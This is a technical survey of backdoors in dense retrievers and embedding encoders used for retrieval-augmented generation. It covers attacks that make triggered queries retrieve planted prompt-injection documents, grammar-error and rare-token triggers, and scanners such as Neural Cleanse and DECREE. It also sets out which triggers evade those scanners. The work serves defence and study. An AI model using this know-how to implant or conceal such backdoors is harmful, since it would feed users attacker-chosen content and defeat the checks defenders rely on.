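# Scanning and repairing embedding models and retrievers for implanted backdoors

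## How a dense retriever works and what a backdoor in one does

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that maps an input (a sentence, a passage, an image) to a vector, its embedding, so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. A dense retriever is a search system that uses such a model to embed the user's query and return the documents whose embeddings lie closest. Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from the documents the retriever returns. Developers often reuse a published checkpoint (a saved set of weights) because training a retriever is expensive, according to *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026). Whoever supplied the checkpoint may have hidden a backdoor in it, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A backdoored retriever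 returns the results the attacker wants when a query contains the trigger, and ordinary results otherwise.

A defender who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor and try to remove it. Researchers developed most detection and removal methods on classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. An encoder outputs a vector instead of a label, so it is an open question how many of these methods carry over. It is also unclear how many would work against an attacker who expects them.

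### From a query to a short list of documents

The design behind most of the attacks below comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They used two separate encoders, one for questions (here $f$) and one for passages ($g$), each of them a BERT language model with an output of 768 numbers. The score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

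$$s(q,d) = f(q)\cdot g(d)$$

Many other retrievers use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A network that read the question and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to reprocess every passage for each question. The dot product compares a question vector and a passage vector that are computed separately, so Karpukhin and colleagues could embed 21 million Wikipedia passages once, store the vectors in an index, and at run time embed only the question and look up the $k$ nearest passages (top-$k$ search, with $k$ usually between 20 and 100 in their setting).

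The index also matters for defense because its vectors come from a particular passage encoder. A defender who alters that encoder has to embed the whole corpus again, as Xu and colleagues did for every repaired checkpoint they tested. Some attacks leave the document encoder unchanged. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) trained only the query encoder, so the backdoor is entirely in that encoder and the document vectors are the same as in the original model.

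A toy example has three documents and two-dimensional embeddings. Document A explains how long cooked rice keeps, B is a recipe for leftover rice, and C is an advertisement for refrigerators. Their embeddings are A = (0.96, 0.28), B = (0.80, 0.60) and C = (0.28, 0.96), all of length one. A user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the query encoder maps the question to (1, 0). The scores are 0.96 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.28 for C, so with $k = 2$ the language model receives A and B.

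### What contrastive training rewards

Encoders learn such vectors by contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together in the embedding space and pushes non-matching pairs apart. For each query the trainer supplies a document that answers it, the positive $d^+$, and several that do not, the negatives $d^-_j$. One of the most popular losses is InfoNCE:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,d^-_j)/\tau}}$$

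The numerator grows with the score of the right document. The denominator sums the terms for that document and all its competitors, so the fraction is the probability that a softmax over the scores assigns to the right document. Taking the negative logarithm makes the loss close to 0 when this probability is near 1 and large when it is small. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss, describes it as the cross-entropy of classifying the positive sample correctly among the samples given. In that sense, a retriever trains as a classifier whose classes are the documents in the current batch, and those classes are gone when training ends.

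The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the closest negative counts relative to the others. In the toy example, with A as the positive and $\tau = 1$, the negatives B and C have softmax weights of 0.85 and 0.51, relative to 1 for the positive. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.20 and 0.001, so C has almost no effect on the loss. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned at $\tau = 0.01$, where a gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity changes the softmax weight by a factor of about 150.

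Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, writes the same loss in a form that shows what it can and cannot see:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{(s(q,d^-_j) - s(q,d^+))/\tau}\Big)$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Whiteley also proves that, as the number of negatives $k$ grows, the expected loss minus $\log k$ differs from a measure of search quality by a term of order $1/k$. That measure compares a softmax search using the learned embeddings with an ideal search, whose notion of similarity comes from the process that generated the positive pairs. The training pairs therefore determine what counts as similar, and an attacker who controls some of them can train the encoder to match a triggered query to a document of the attacker's choice. The attack uses the ordinary loss and adds no part to the network that a defender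 could find by reading its architecture.

### What a backdoor has to change

A backdoor in a retriever does harm only if it changes which documents come back, so the trigger has to move some document across the boundary between rank $k$ and rank $k+1$. Xu and colleagues express this with the score margin between two documents, $m(q; d_i, d_j) = s(q,d_i) - s(q,d_j)$, which is positive when $d_i$ ranks above $d_j$. If a trigger added 0.3 to every score in the toy example, A, B and C would score 1.26, 1.10 and 0.58, but the margins would not change and the user would still get A and B.

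The table shows two triggers that shift the query vector by different amounts.

| Document | Ordinary query (1, 0) | Smaller shift (0.8, 0.6) | Larger shift (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, storage advice | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| B, recipe | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C, advertisement | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Returned with $k = 2$ | A, B | B, A | B, C |

The smaller shift raises the advertisement's score from 0.28 to 0.80, but the advertisement stays outside the top two. Only the larger shift turns the margin of C over A positive (from −0.68 to +0.14), and the useful document drops out. The smaller shift does swap A and B, which can affect the downstream language model. Clop and Teglia found that models followed a planted instruction less often when its document was further down the list.

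A trigger can move the query's embedding a long way without changing the results, because a shift that has the same dot product with every document adds the same amount to every score. When several documents are nearly tied around rank $k$, even a tiny shift can change which ones are retrieved. A scanner can therefore use the size of the shift as evidence that the model reacts to something, but it has to check the effect on retrieval separately against a corpus.

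### Where triggered queries go

Published attacks differ in the destination of the triggered query, and a scanner built to find one kind of destination can miss another.

In the simplest case, Clop and Teglia trained a retriever to answer queries on a chosen topic with one planted document that carries instructions for the language model. For questions about Alzheimer's disease, the document ranked first every time in a small medical collection and 99% of the time in a collection of more than 5 million documents. For nutrition, a broader topic with no defining keyword, it ranked first 97% and 98% of the time. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports the same kind of control over code search, where the backdoor retrieved specific malicious code with up to 15 times the success rate of baseline poisoning methods. Xu and colleagues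 also steered queries to an existing encyclopedia article in a corpus that the attacker could not edit, so an attacker does not always need to plant a document.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's documents can target a region of the embedding space instead. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) describes fine-tuning a sentence encoder so that all sentences containing the trigger have embeddings close to one chosen vector. For a triggered query, a retriever with such an encoder would return whatever documents lie near that vector, so the same attack would return different documents from different corpora.

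In a third family of attacks, triggered queries match a set of planted passages. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built BaD-DPR, a retriever in which queries with grammatical errors tend to match passages that also contain them. They planted 10,000 such passages in a corpus of 21 million (0.048%). Between 9% and 52% of ungrammatical queries, depending on the dataset, then had at least one planted passage in the top five results, against at most 1.5% of error-free queries. Because the backdoor is a learned match between the query's style and the passage's style, a scanner may have no single target to recover. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) implanted several triggers in one retriever, each tied to its own planted texts, so finding one backdoor does not rule out others.

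Finally, an untargeted backdoor only drives triggered queries away from useful evidence, so different queries can retrieve different useless passages. In the version by Xu and colleagues, triggered questions retrieve passages of low relevance from an unmodified corpus, and a search agent's answer scores fall by 19 to 31 points.

### What sets the backdoor off

The classic trigger is a rare token, a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text. Cheng and colleagues used "cf", "mn" and "tq" for cases where the attacker types the trigger on purpose. Ordinary testing will not reveal such a trigger because it almost never fires by accident. But it is also short and fixed, which makes it the easiest kind for an optimizer to search for.

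Triggers can be ordinary words or phrases that innocent users will type themselves. Cheng and colleagues also used stock phrases such as "Can you tell me?", and Xu and colleagues used the word "author", which occurs naturally in 0.8% of the questions in one public dataset (TriviaQA) and 3.0% in another (MuSiQue). A defender's collection of "clean" queries may therefore already contain triggered ones. These give a scanner real examples to find, if it can tell them apart from the rest.

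A trigger made of grammatical errors is even harder to reduce to a single string. Long and colleagues used 27 types of error from essays by learners of English. When they trained on one type at a time, verb-form errors brought a planted passage into the top five for 20% of queries, and preposition errors did so for only 2%. Clop and Teglia use a topic as the trigger. Queries about Alzheimer's disease at least share the keyword "Alzheimer", but queries about nutrition have no single word in common for a scanner to recover.

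### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this setting has the model's weights, and so can compute the embedding of any input and the gradients needed for optimization. The defender usually also has some clean queries, perhaps with matching documents, and normally the corpus, since the victim builds the index. Sometimes the defender also has a reference model trusted to be free of the backdoor, such as the base checkpoint from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Comparing the two models helps, but fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the weights and embeddings, so a difference alone does not prove that the suspect model has one.

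The defender does not have the training data, the trigger or the target, and does not know which of the four destinations to expect or whether there is a backdoor at all. In the attacks by Long and colleagues and by Clop and Teglia, the party that trains the retriever on poisoned data has that data and could in principle inspect it, but anyone who downloads the resulting checkpoint cannot.

A defender with these means may attempt three jobs. Judging a model means deciding whether a checkpoint contains a backdoor. Flagging an input means deciding whether a particular query carries the trigger while the suspect model stays in use. Repairing a model means changing its weights so that the trigger stops working but ordinary retrieval still works. Further training on trusted data does not always achieve this.

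Success at one defensive task is weak evidence of success at another. Xu and colleagues measured how well detectors separate triggered from clean questions in a backdoored retriever, and they state that this does not determine whether a given model is backdoored. Even a clean retriever gives some queries unusually high scores, so a defender checking a newly downloaded model needs to know whether its highest scores are higher than a clean model would give.

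### How to read the numbers

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker wants. For retrievers it is usually reported at a cutoff $k$, where a query counts as a success if at least one of the attacker's documents is among the top $k$ results. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, BaD-DPR's ASR for ungrammatical queries rises from 19% at $k = 5$ to 46% at $k = 50$. An untargeted backdoor has no attacker's document to count, so its effect has to be measured as a loss of retrieval accuracy or answer quality. Computing any of these measures requires the trigger, so researchers can report ASR after a repair, but a real defender has to infer the ASR.

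Clean utility is the performance on ordinary queries, which an attacker tries to preserve. Common measures are precision at $k$ (the share of the top $k$ documents that are relevant) and top-$k$ retrieval accuracy (the share of questions for which the answer is somewhere in the top $k$). Clean utility is a poor way to detect a backdoor. In Clop and Teglia's tests, the precision of backdoored retrievers stayed within 0.01 of that of a retriever fine-tuned without a backdoor at every cutoff, and both kinds did at least as well as the original model. Top-$k$ retrieval accuracy can also look tolerable during an attack. For BaD-DPR on ungrammatical Natural Questions queries, the top 50 still included the right passage for 73% of questions, but included it without any planted passages for only 42%. Long and colleagues call the stricter figure safe retrieval accuracy.

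Evaluating detectors that score inputs requires a measure that does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random triggered case a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. An AUROC of 10% is still informative, since reversing the scores would give 90%. Xu and colleagues therefore report separation, the distance of AUROC from 50%, averaged over runs. Two runs at 90% and 10% have a mean AUROC of 50% but a separation of 40 points, out of a possible 50.

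Separation somewhat overstates how well a detector works. A defender without labeled examples does not know whether high or low scores indicate a trigger, and chance alone can move a result away from 50% when there are few triggered cases. One of the test sets of Xu and colleagues has 8 triggered questions among 1,000, and a detector that scores at random would land about 8 points from 50% on it, on average. With 30 triggered questions, it would land about 4 points away. A detector with high separation can also still raise too many false alarms to be usable. On the set with 8 triggered questions, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions would raise about 50 false alarms and at most 8 true ones.

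## Why classifier scanners need a target label, and what can replace it

A defender who has just downloaded a checkpoint has no triggered inputs to test it with. For classifiers, the usual solution is trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input change that brings out a hidden behavior. The search needs a target, and the defender can try each class label in turn, but an encoder has no list of labels to try.

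### Neural Cleanse, step by step

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) scans an image classifier for classes that any image can be moved into by changing unusually few pixels. If a backdoor sends every image with a certain 16-pixel sticker to the class "stop sign", changing 16 pixels is enough to move any image into that class. For a class without a backdoor, the defender would have to change much more of the image.

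The scanner represents a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colors, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Applying them to a clean image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. For a candidate label $y_t$, the scanner then solves

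$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, h(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images, where $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term pushes all the images toward the candidate label, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images ended up in the candidate class. Repeating the search for every label gives one mask size per label.

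Last, the scanner checks whether one mask is abnormally small. It computes the median mask size and each mask's distance from that median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The scanner marks a label as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

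The mask sizes below are invented, for a classifier of the ten handwritten digits.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 79 | 104 | 68 | 85 | 12 | 92 | 60 | 98 | 75 | 81 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 68 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.82 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

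The median size is 80 and the median distance is 12, so the denominator is 17.8. Label 4 has an index of 68 / 17.8 = 3.82, and the scanner reports it as the target. The next-smallest mask, for label 6, has an index of 1.12.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all six infected models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact trigger, and the trigger it reconstructed was often smaller than the real one. In one face recognizer, the attacker's square had a mask size of 3,481, and the scanner found a trigger with a mask size of 311 that worked as well.

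### What the test assumes about the other labels

The index compares labels with each other, so it depends on most of them being clean and on the real trigger being small. If the mask for label 4 in the example were 45 instead of 12, its index would be 1.97 and the scan would miss the backdoor. If five of the ten labels had a backdoor with a mask of 12, the index for each would drop to 0.67. Wang and colleagues saw both effects on a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels. The index fell below the threshold when the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, and the test became unreliable once more than 8 labels had backdoors. In the second case, the inversion step still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and only the comparison between labels failed.

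A clean label can also look infected. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can find a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. On the CIFAR-10 image set, for example, the trigger it reconstructed for "airplane" resembled an airplane. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the patch triggers it was designed to find.

The 95% figure attached to the threshold of 2 comes from a normal distribution and applies to one label at a time. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) misreads it by describing any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. On an infected face recognizer with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues flagged the right label and 23 clean ones. A normal distribution puts about 2.3% of values more than two standard deviations below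 the middle, which would be 29 of those labels. The clean version of the model had no label above 2, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide, but false alarms become a problem as the number of labels grows.

ABS (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) stimulates one internal neuron at a time and records how the network's outputs change. It flags any neuron that strongly raises one label whatever the input, then tries to reconstruct a trigger that works through that neuron. Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one sample input per label, fewer than Neural Cleanse needs. ABS still needs labels, though, because it defines a suspicious neuron as one that favors a particular label.

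### What is missing in an encoder

Neural Cleanse does not work on an encoder because an encoder has no class labels. The method needs a target label $y_t$ to compute its loss $\ell(y_t, h(x'))$ and other labels to compare with the target in its outlier test.

Embedding coordinates cannot replace target labels. Applying the same rotation to the query and document vectors changes their coordinates but preserves every dot product, and therefore every search result. A trigger that raises one coordinate therefore means little by itself.

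*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), similarly finds that tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary from image to image and with backdoors that come from a compromised pre-trained encoder.

### Scanning a classifier built on top of the encoder

One workaround is to train an ordinary classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an image encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and then backdoored. The backdoor's target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so triggered images got embeddings close to that picture's. They then trained three classifiers this way and ran both scanners on each.

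| Classifier's task | Includes the target class | Accuracy | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | ABS score (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | yes | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10, everyday objects | no | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | no | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

The ABS score is the success rate of the trigger that ABS reconstructs. Both scanners detected the backdoor when the classifier's task contained the target and missed it in the other two cases, even though all three cases used the same encoder. To use this method, a defender would have to guess which task the attacker was targeting.

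The two failures are a little surprising, because if all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, any classifier should give nearly all of them the same label, and that label should look infected. A house number resembles none of the objects or traffic signs, so its embedding is probably close to the boundary between several classes, where small differences decide which label each image gets. The experiment covers one encoder, and 2.18 is not far above the threshold. In a separate timing comparison, Neural Cleanse missed one backdoored encoder even with a classifier trained on the target's own dataset.

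Some uses of an encoder have no classifier to scan. Feng and colleagues give the example of zero-shot classification, where a model compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of captions the user supplies at run time and picks the closest caption. A retriever is in the same position, with documents in place of captions.

Meta-classifiers don't need a target label. MNTD trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Feng and colleagues note that it needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and that producing one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours. Producing the backdoored encoders one at a time would take more than 11 years. Fine-tuning copies of an existing encoder, as many attackers do, would take much less computing. But the defender would still have to choose which backdoors to train on, and the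 meta-classifier may not recognize kinds that were not in its training set.

### One search per document

For a retriever, the possible targets are the documents in its corpus. For each document $d$, a defender could search for a small change to the queries that brings them all close to $g(d)$, then check whether one document needs an abnormally small change. The mathematics of Neural Cleanse carries over with little modification.

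Testing every document in a large corpus as a possible target would take too long. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label to scan a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. At 15 seconds per document, scanning a corpus of ten million documents would take nearly five years. Larger models take longer per label. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan of a bigger face recognizer, with 2,622 labels, would take up to 17 days, or about 560 seconds per label. At that rate, the same corpus would take almost 180 years.

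They also describe a faster variant, which stops every search after a few iterations, ranks the labels, and finishes the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 others chosen at random. It cut the time by 75%, which would reduce five years to a little over one. A defender could also split the ten million searches among a thousand processors, which would take about two days.

More computing power would not prevent false positives. If 2.3% of clean documents fell below the threshold, as a normal distribution would predict, the scan would flag about 230,000 documents in a clean retriever. A stricter threshold would help, but setting it would require a good model of how easy clean documents are to reach. Some are easy to reach without a backdoor. For example, adding "leftover rice" to any question moves it toward recipes for leftover rice. The target may also be missing from the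 list, because an attacker can plant it after the scan.

Grouping the corpus into topics would shorten the list. Scanning 1,000 topics at 15 seconds each would take about four hours. But a single planted document barely changes the average embedding when it is grouped with ten thousand others, so a search aimed at the average could miss it, much as the traffic-sign classifier missed the house number.

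### Three substitutes for a label

A search for a hidden trigger doesn't need a list of targets if it optimizes some other sign of a backdoor. Each of the three candidate signs depends on an assumption about where the encoder places triggered queries. Below, $u_i$ is the suspect encoder's embedding of the $i$-th clean query with a candidate trigger $t$ added, scaled to length one, and $N$ is the number of queries. With any of the three, the search must also keep $t$ small, since a long enough insertion can change any query's meaning.

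The simplest sign is that triggered inputs collapse onto each other. The search looks for a trigger that makes the average similarity between embeddings as high as possible:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i\cdot u_j$$

Feng and colleagues use this idea in their scanner, DECREE. On 1,024 random images, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. This sign depends on the attack mapping all triggered inputs to nearly the same embedding, as the attack in *Apple of Sodom* does.

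A retriever backdoor can succeed without a full collapse, because the planted document only has to outrank the others. Suppose every triggered query had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the planted document, and the remaining parts of the queries' embeddings were unrelated to each other. The average similarity between two queries would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a scanner with a threshold of 0.99 would miss the backdoor. A collapse test also suits the grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues poorly, because the triggered queries have no single target and can keep most of their original meaning.

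A second sign is that triggered inputs map to a fixed output vector $v$. The search maximizes the average of $u_i\cdot v$ over triggers and vectors. When the defender doesn't know $v$, this is the same search as before, because the best $v$ for a given trigger points along the mean of the $u_i$. The average similarity to that $v$ is the length of the mean, and the square of that length is $C(t)$.

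The fixed vector $v$ helps when the defender knows something about it. If each document's embedding is a candidate for $v$, the method again needs one search per document. The defender can instead search once for a trigger that collapses embeddings to one vector, then look up which documents lie near that vector. This replaces ten million inversions with one inversion and one index lookup. Like the collapse test, it assumes that each trigger has a single destination. A model with several triggers, such as those in TrojanRAG, would need several searches that avoid vectors already found.

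Both signs miss untargeted backdoors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the trigger rotated every query's embedding by 90 degrees. In the earlier example with three documents, the question about cooked rice would move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and retrieve the refrigerator advertisement first. Another query at (0.8, 0.6) would move to (−0.6, 0.8). Rotations preserve angles, so the similarity between the two queries would stay at 0.8. $C(t)$ would therefore not change, even though retrieval would fail.

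The remaining sign is that the suspect departs from a clean reference. If $r_i$ is the reference model's embedding of the same triggered query, the search maximizes

$$D(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\cdot r_i$$

This comparison assumes nothing about where the trigger sends inputs. In the rotation example, if the reference ignored the trigger, $D(t)$ would be 1, the value for vectors at right angles. The reference also helps with the airplane problem, because a shortcut that any model trained on the same data would learn should appear in both models and cancel out. Two of the attack types that Feng and colleagues tested make the comparison easier, because the attacker trains the backdoored encoder to reproduce the clean encoder's embeddings on clean images, so the two encoders differ mainly when the trigger is present.

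This sign depends on having a clean reference model. If the base checkpoint already contained the backdoor and the suspect inherited it, the two models would agree on triggered queries and the search would find nothing. A search that maximizes disagreement may also find a phrase whose meaning changed through legitimate fine-tuning. A backdoor that only needs to swap two nearly tied documents can go unnoticed among these ordinary differences.

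### Comparing two unrelated models

$D(t)$ requires both models to use the same embedding space, which is roughly true of a checkpoint and its fine-tuned version but not of two models with separate training histories. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem for face recognition systems that have no fixed list of people. These systems embed a face and compare it with stored embeddings, as a retriever does with a query.

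The method sends each image to two models and translates one embedding into the other model's space with a linear map, $e' = We + c$. It flags the image if the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second model's own embedding falls below a threshold. Unnervik and colleagues fitted the map on about 13,000 unlabeled photographs in seconds on a consumer graphics processor. Neither model has to be clean, because the attacker would need the same backdoor in both to keep them in agreement.

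In the experiments, a person wearing a trigger pattern passed as one specific other person. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary faces, the pairs missed 22% of triggered images on average, with a range of under 1% to 49%. A threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary faces lowered the misses to 13% or less. But at that threshold, clean pairs, which had no backdoor, also flagged between 13% and 31% of the images with a pattern.

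The choice of partner strongly affected detection. With the larger trigger and the 1% threshold, a backdoored FaceNet paired with a clean FaceNet missed at most 2% of triggered images. Paired with InsightFace, which has a different architecture and training set, it missed 37% or 49%, depending on the direction of translation. This suggests that a clean copy of a retriever's base model would be a much better partner than an unrelated encoder, although experiments on faces don't show how large the advantage would be for text.

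Model pairing needs no target and could in principle detect an untargeted backdoor. However, it flags inputs at runtime, so both models must keep running, and an alarm does not show which one has the backdoor. To vet a checkpoint before using it, a defender would have to add a search for triggers that maximize the disagreement between the two models. That search would probably also find inputs where the linear map is inaccurate, because the optimizer can move far from the data used to fit the map.

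## Trigger inversion in image encoders without labels

DECREE, the scanner by Feng and colleagues, needs neither a target label nor a classifier, because it searches for a trigger that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical. In the measurement described earlier, the attacker's real trigger had this effect in a backdoored encoder (average similarity 0.99) but not in a clean one (0.29), and the backdoored encoder placed all the triggered images close to the attacker's target. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat that measurement, so DECREE searches for the smallest change to the images that has the same effect.

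### Measuring how easily an encoder collapses

If a sticker covers the whole image, all images become identical, so any encoder gives them the same embedding, whether or not it has a backdoor. DECREE therefore measures how much of the image a sticker must cover to make the embeddings nearly the same. Feng and colleagues found that this area is much smaller for a backdoored encoder.

DECREE builds the altered image $x'$ from a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, exactly as Neural Cleanse does. It starts from a random trigger and solves

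$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(x'_i), f(x'_j)\big) > 0.99$$

where $f$ is the encoder and the sum runs over all pairs in a batch of images ($N = 128$ in one of the tests). Neural Cleanse compares each output with a chosen label, while this constraint compares the outputs only with each other. It is a strict constraint, because an average similarity of 0.99 between pairs puts the embeddings at an angle of only about 6 degrees to their common direction.

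Feng and colleagues write the mask the opposite way, with 1 keeping the original pixel, but they also minimize its sum. Taken literally, that objective would favor a trigger that covers the whole image. The sizes they report only make sense if the sum measures how much of the image the trigger replaces, as it does here.

Dividing the mask's size by the largest size possible for that image format gives a score between 0 and 1. A 32 × 32 color image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. For a backdoor triggered by a 10 × 10 white square, the average mask size was 114, summed over the three color channels, so the score was 114 / 3,072 = 0.037. The search found a trigger equivalent to about 38 fully replaced pixels, while the attacker's square covered 100.

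DECREE produces only one mask per encoder, so it can't compare masks across labels as Neural Cleanse does. It uses a fixed threshold instead and reports a backdoor when the score is below 0.1, which is about 102 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Feng and colleagues defend this choice with tests on white squares that covered between 2.4% and 19.1% of the image. The scores rose only from 0.012 to 0.049, because the encoder learns just part of the trigger, and they argue that an attacker would avoid a larger patch as too conspicuous. The color of the patch mattered more than its size. Green and purple squares scored about 0.08, more than twice the score of a white square of the same size. These figures are averages over five encoders, so individual encoders with colored triggers may have come close to the threshold.

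### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Some were image encoders trained on images alone, and the others were versions of CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders trained to match images with captions. The attacker's target was either an image or a caption. In the main experiments, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image.

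| Encoder and target | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only encoder, image target | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| CLIP, image target | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, caption target | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The AUROC over all 444 encoders was 99.8%, even though they differed in architecture, training data and image size. But all the backdoors in the test set were strong. For image targets, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered images in a downstream classifier. A weaker backdoor would probably collapse the embeddings less and be harder to find.

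All three misses came from one setting, where the target was a set of captions about the word "one". DECREE found 9 of the 12 backdoored encoders in that setting and cleared all 12 clean ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. A slightly higher threshold would have separated the backdoored encoders from the clean ones. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the many target sentences in a caption attack. The attacker inserts the word into templates such as "a blurry photo of a ..." and "a good photo of the ...", so the triggered images spread over several nearby targets. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the same templates with "truck" and "priority" caused no misses.

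DECREE is also fast, because it runs one search per encoder instead of one per label. It took about 16 seconds on a small image encoder (ResNet18) and 20 seconds on a larger one (ResNet34). Neural Cleanse took about 5 and 10 minutes on classifiers built from these encoder types, and each classifier first took more than an hour to train.

The search needs images, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training set. Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with images from STL-10 and could separate the clean encoders from the backdoored ones. The CLIP results in the table also relied on substitute images, since OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. This makes sense because the attack ties the trigger to the target regardless of the rest of the image. The number of images hardly mattered either. The average score for the white square was 0.034 with 50 images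 and 0.037 with 1,000.

### Triggers the search does not find

DECREE missed two attacks that poison the encoder's training data, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both with scores of about 0.23. In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds a patch to some images of one class, and contrastive training links the patch to that class. CTRL uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image instead of a patch.

According to Feng and colleagues, DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor because the attack barely worked, with an ASR below 10%. If triggered images don't end up close together, there is no collapse to detect. But a backdoor with a weak collapse can still be harmful. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) built encoders with the same attack and measured ASRs between 32% and 48%. They reported that DECREE was about 50% accurate on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which is no better than guessing when half the encoders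 are clean.

DECREE misses CTRL for a different reason, the way it measures trigger size. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that a search that penalizes the sum of the mask tends to push a few pixels to extreme values. A unit of mask has more effect on influential pixels, so the optimizer changes those first. The search is therefore unlikely to reconstruct a trigger that changes every pixel slightly.

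Feng and colleagues had some reason to think this gap didn't matter much. They adapted two attacks from classifiers, one that warps the whole image and one that uses a different trigger for each image. Both had an ASR of about 10% on a ten-class task, so they concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders. Later results show that this is not true in general, since the CTRL backdoors that Zheng and colleagues implanted in encoders trained on CIFAR-10 had ASRs between 60% and 82%. An attacker can also train the encoder to evade the collapse test, which raises the score above 0.1 but makes the backdoor less reliable.

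### Substitutes for the missing label

Other methods restore some kind of target for the search. SSL-Cleanse uses clusters of embeddings, *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) uses reference images, and CLIP-Inspector uses captions.

| Method | What the search optimizes | What the defender supplies besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | The smallest patch that makes all embeddings alike | Unlabeled images |
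| SSL-Cleanse | The smallest or faintest change that moves images toward a given cluster | Unlabeled images that form clusters |
| UNICORN, on encoders | A change, possibly in a transformed version of the image, that moves images toward a reference image | Clean images and one reference image per suspected target |
| CLIP-Inspector | A faint change to the whole image that makes a given caption the best match | Unlabeled images and a list of candidate classes |

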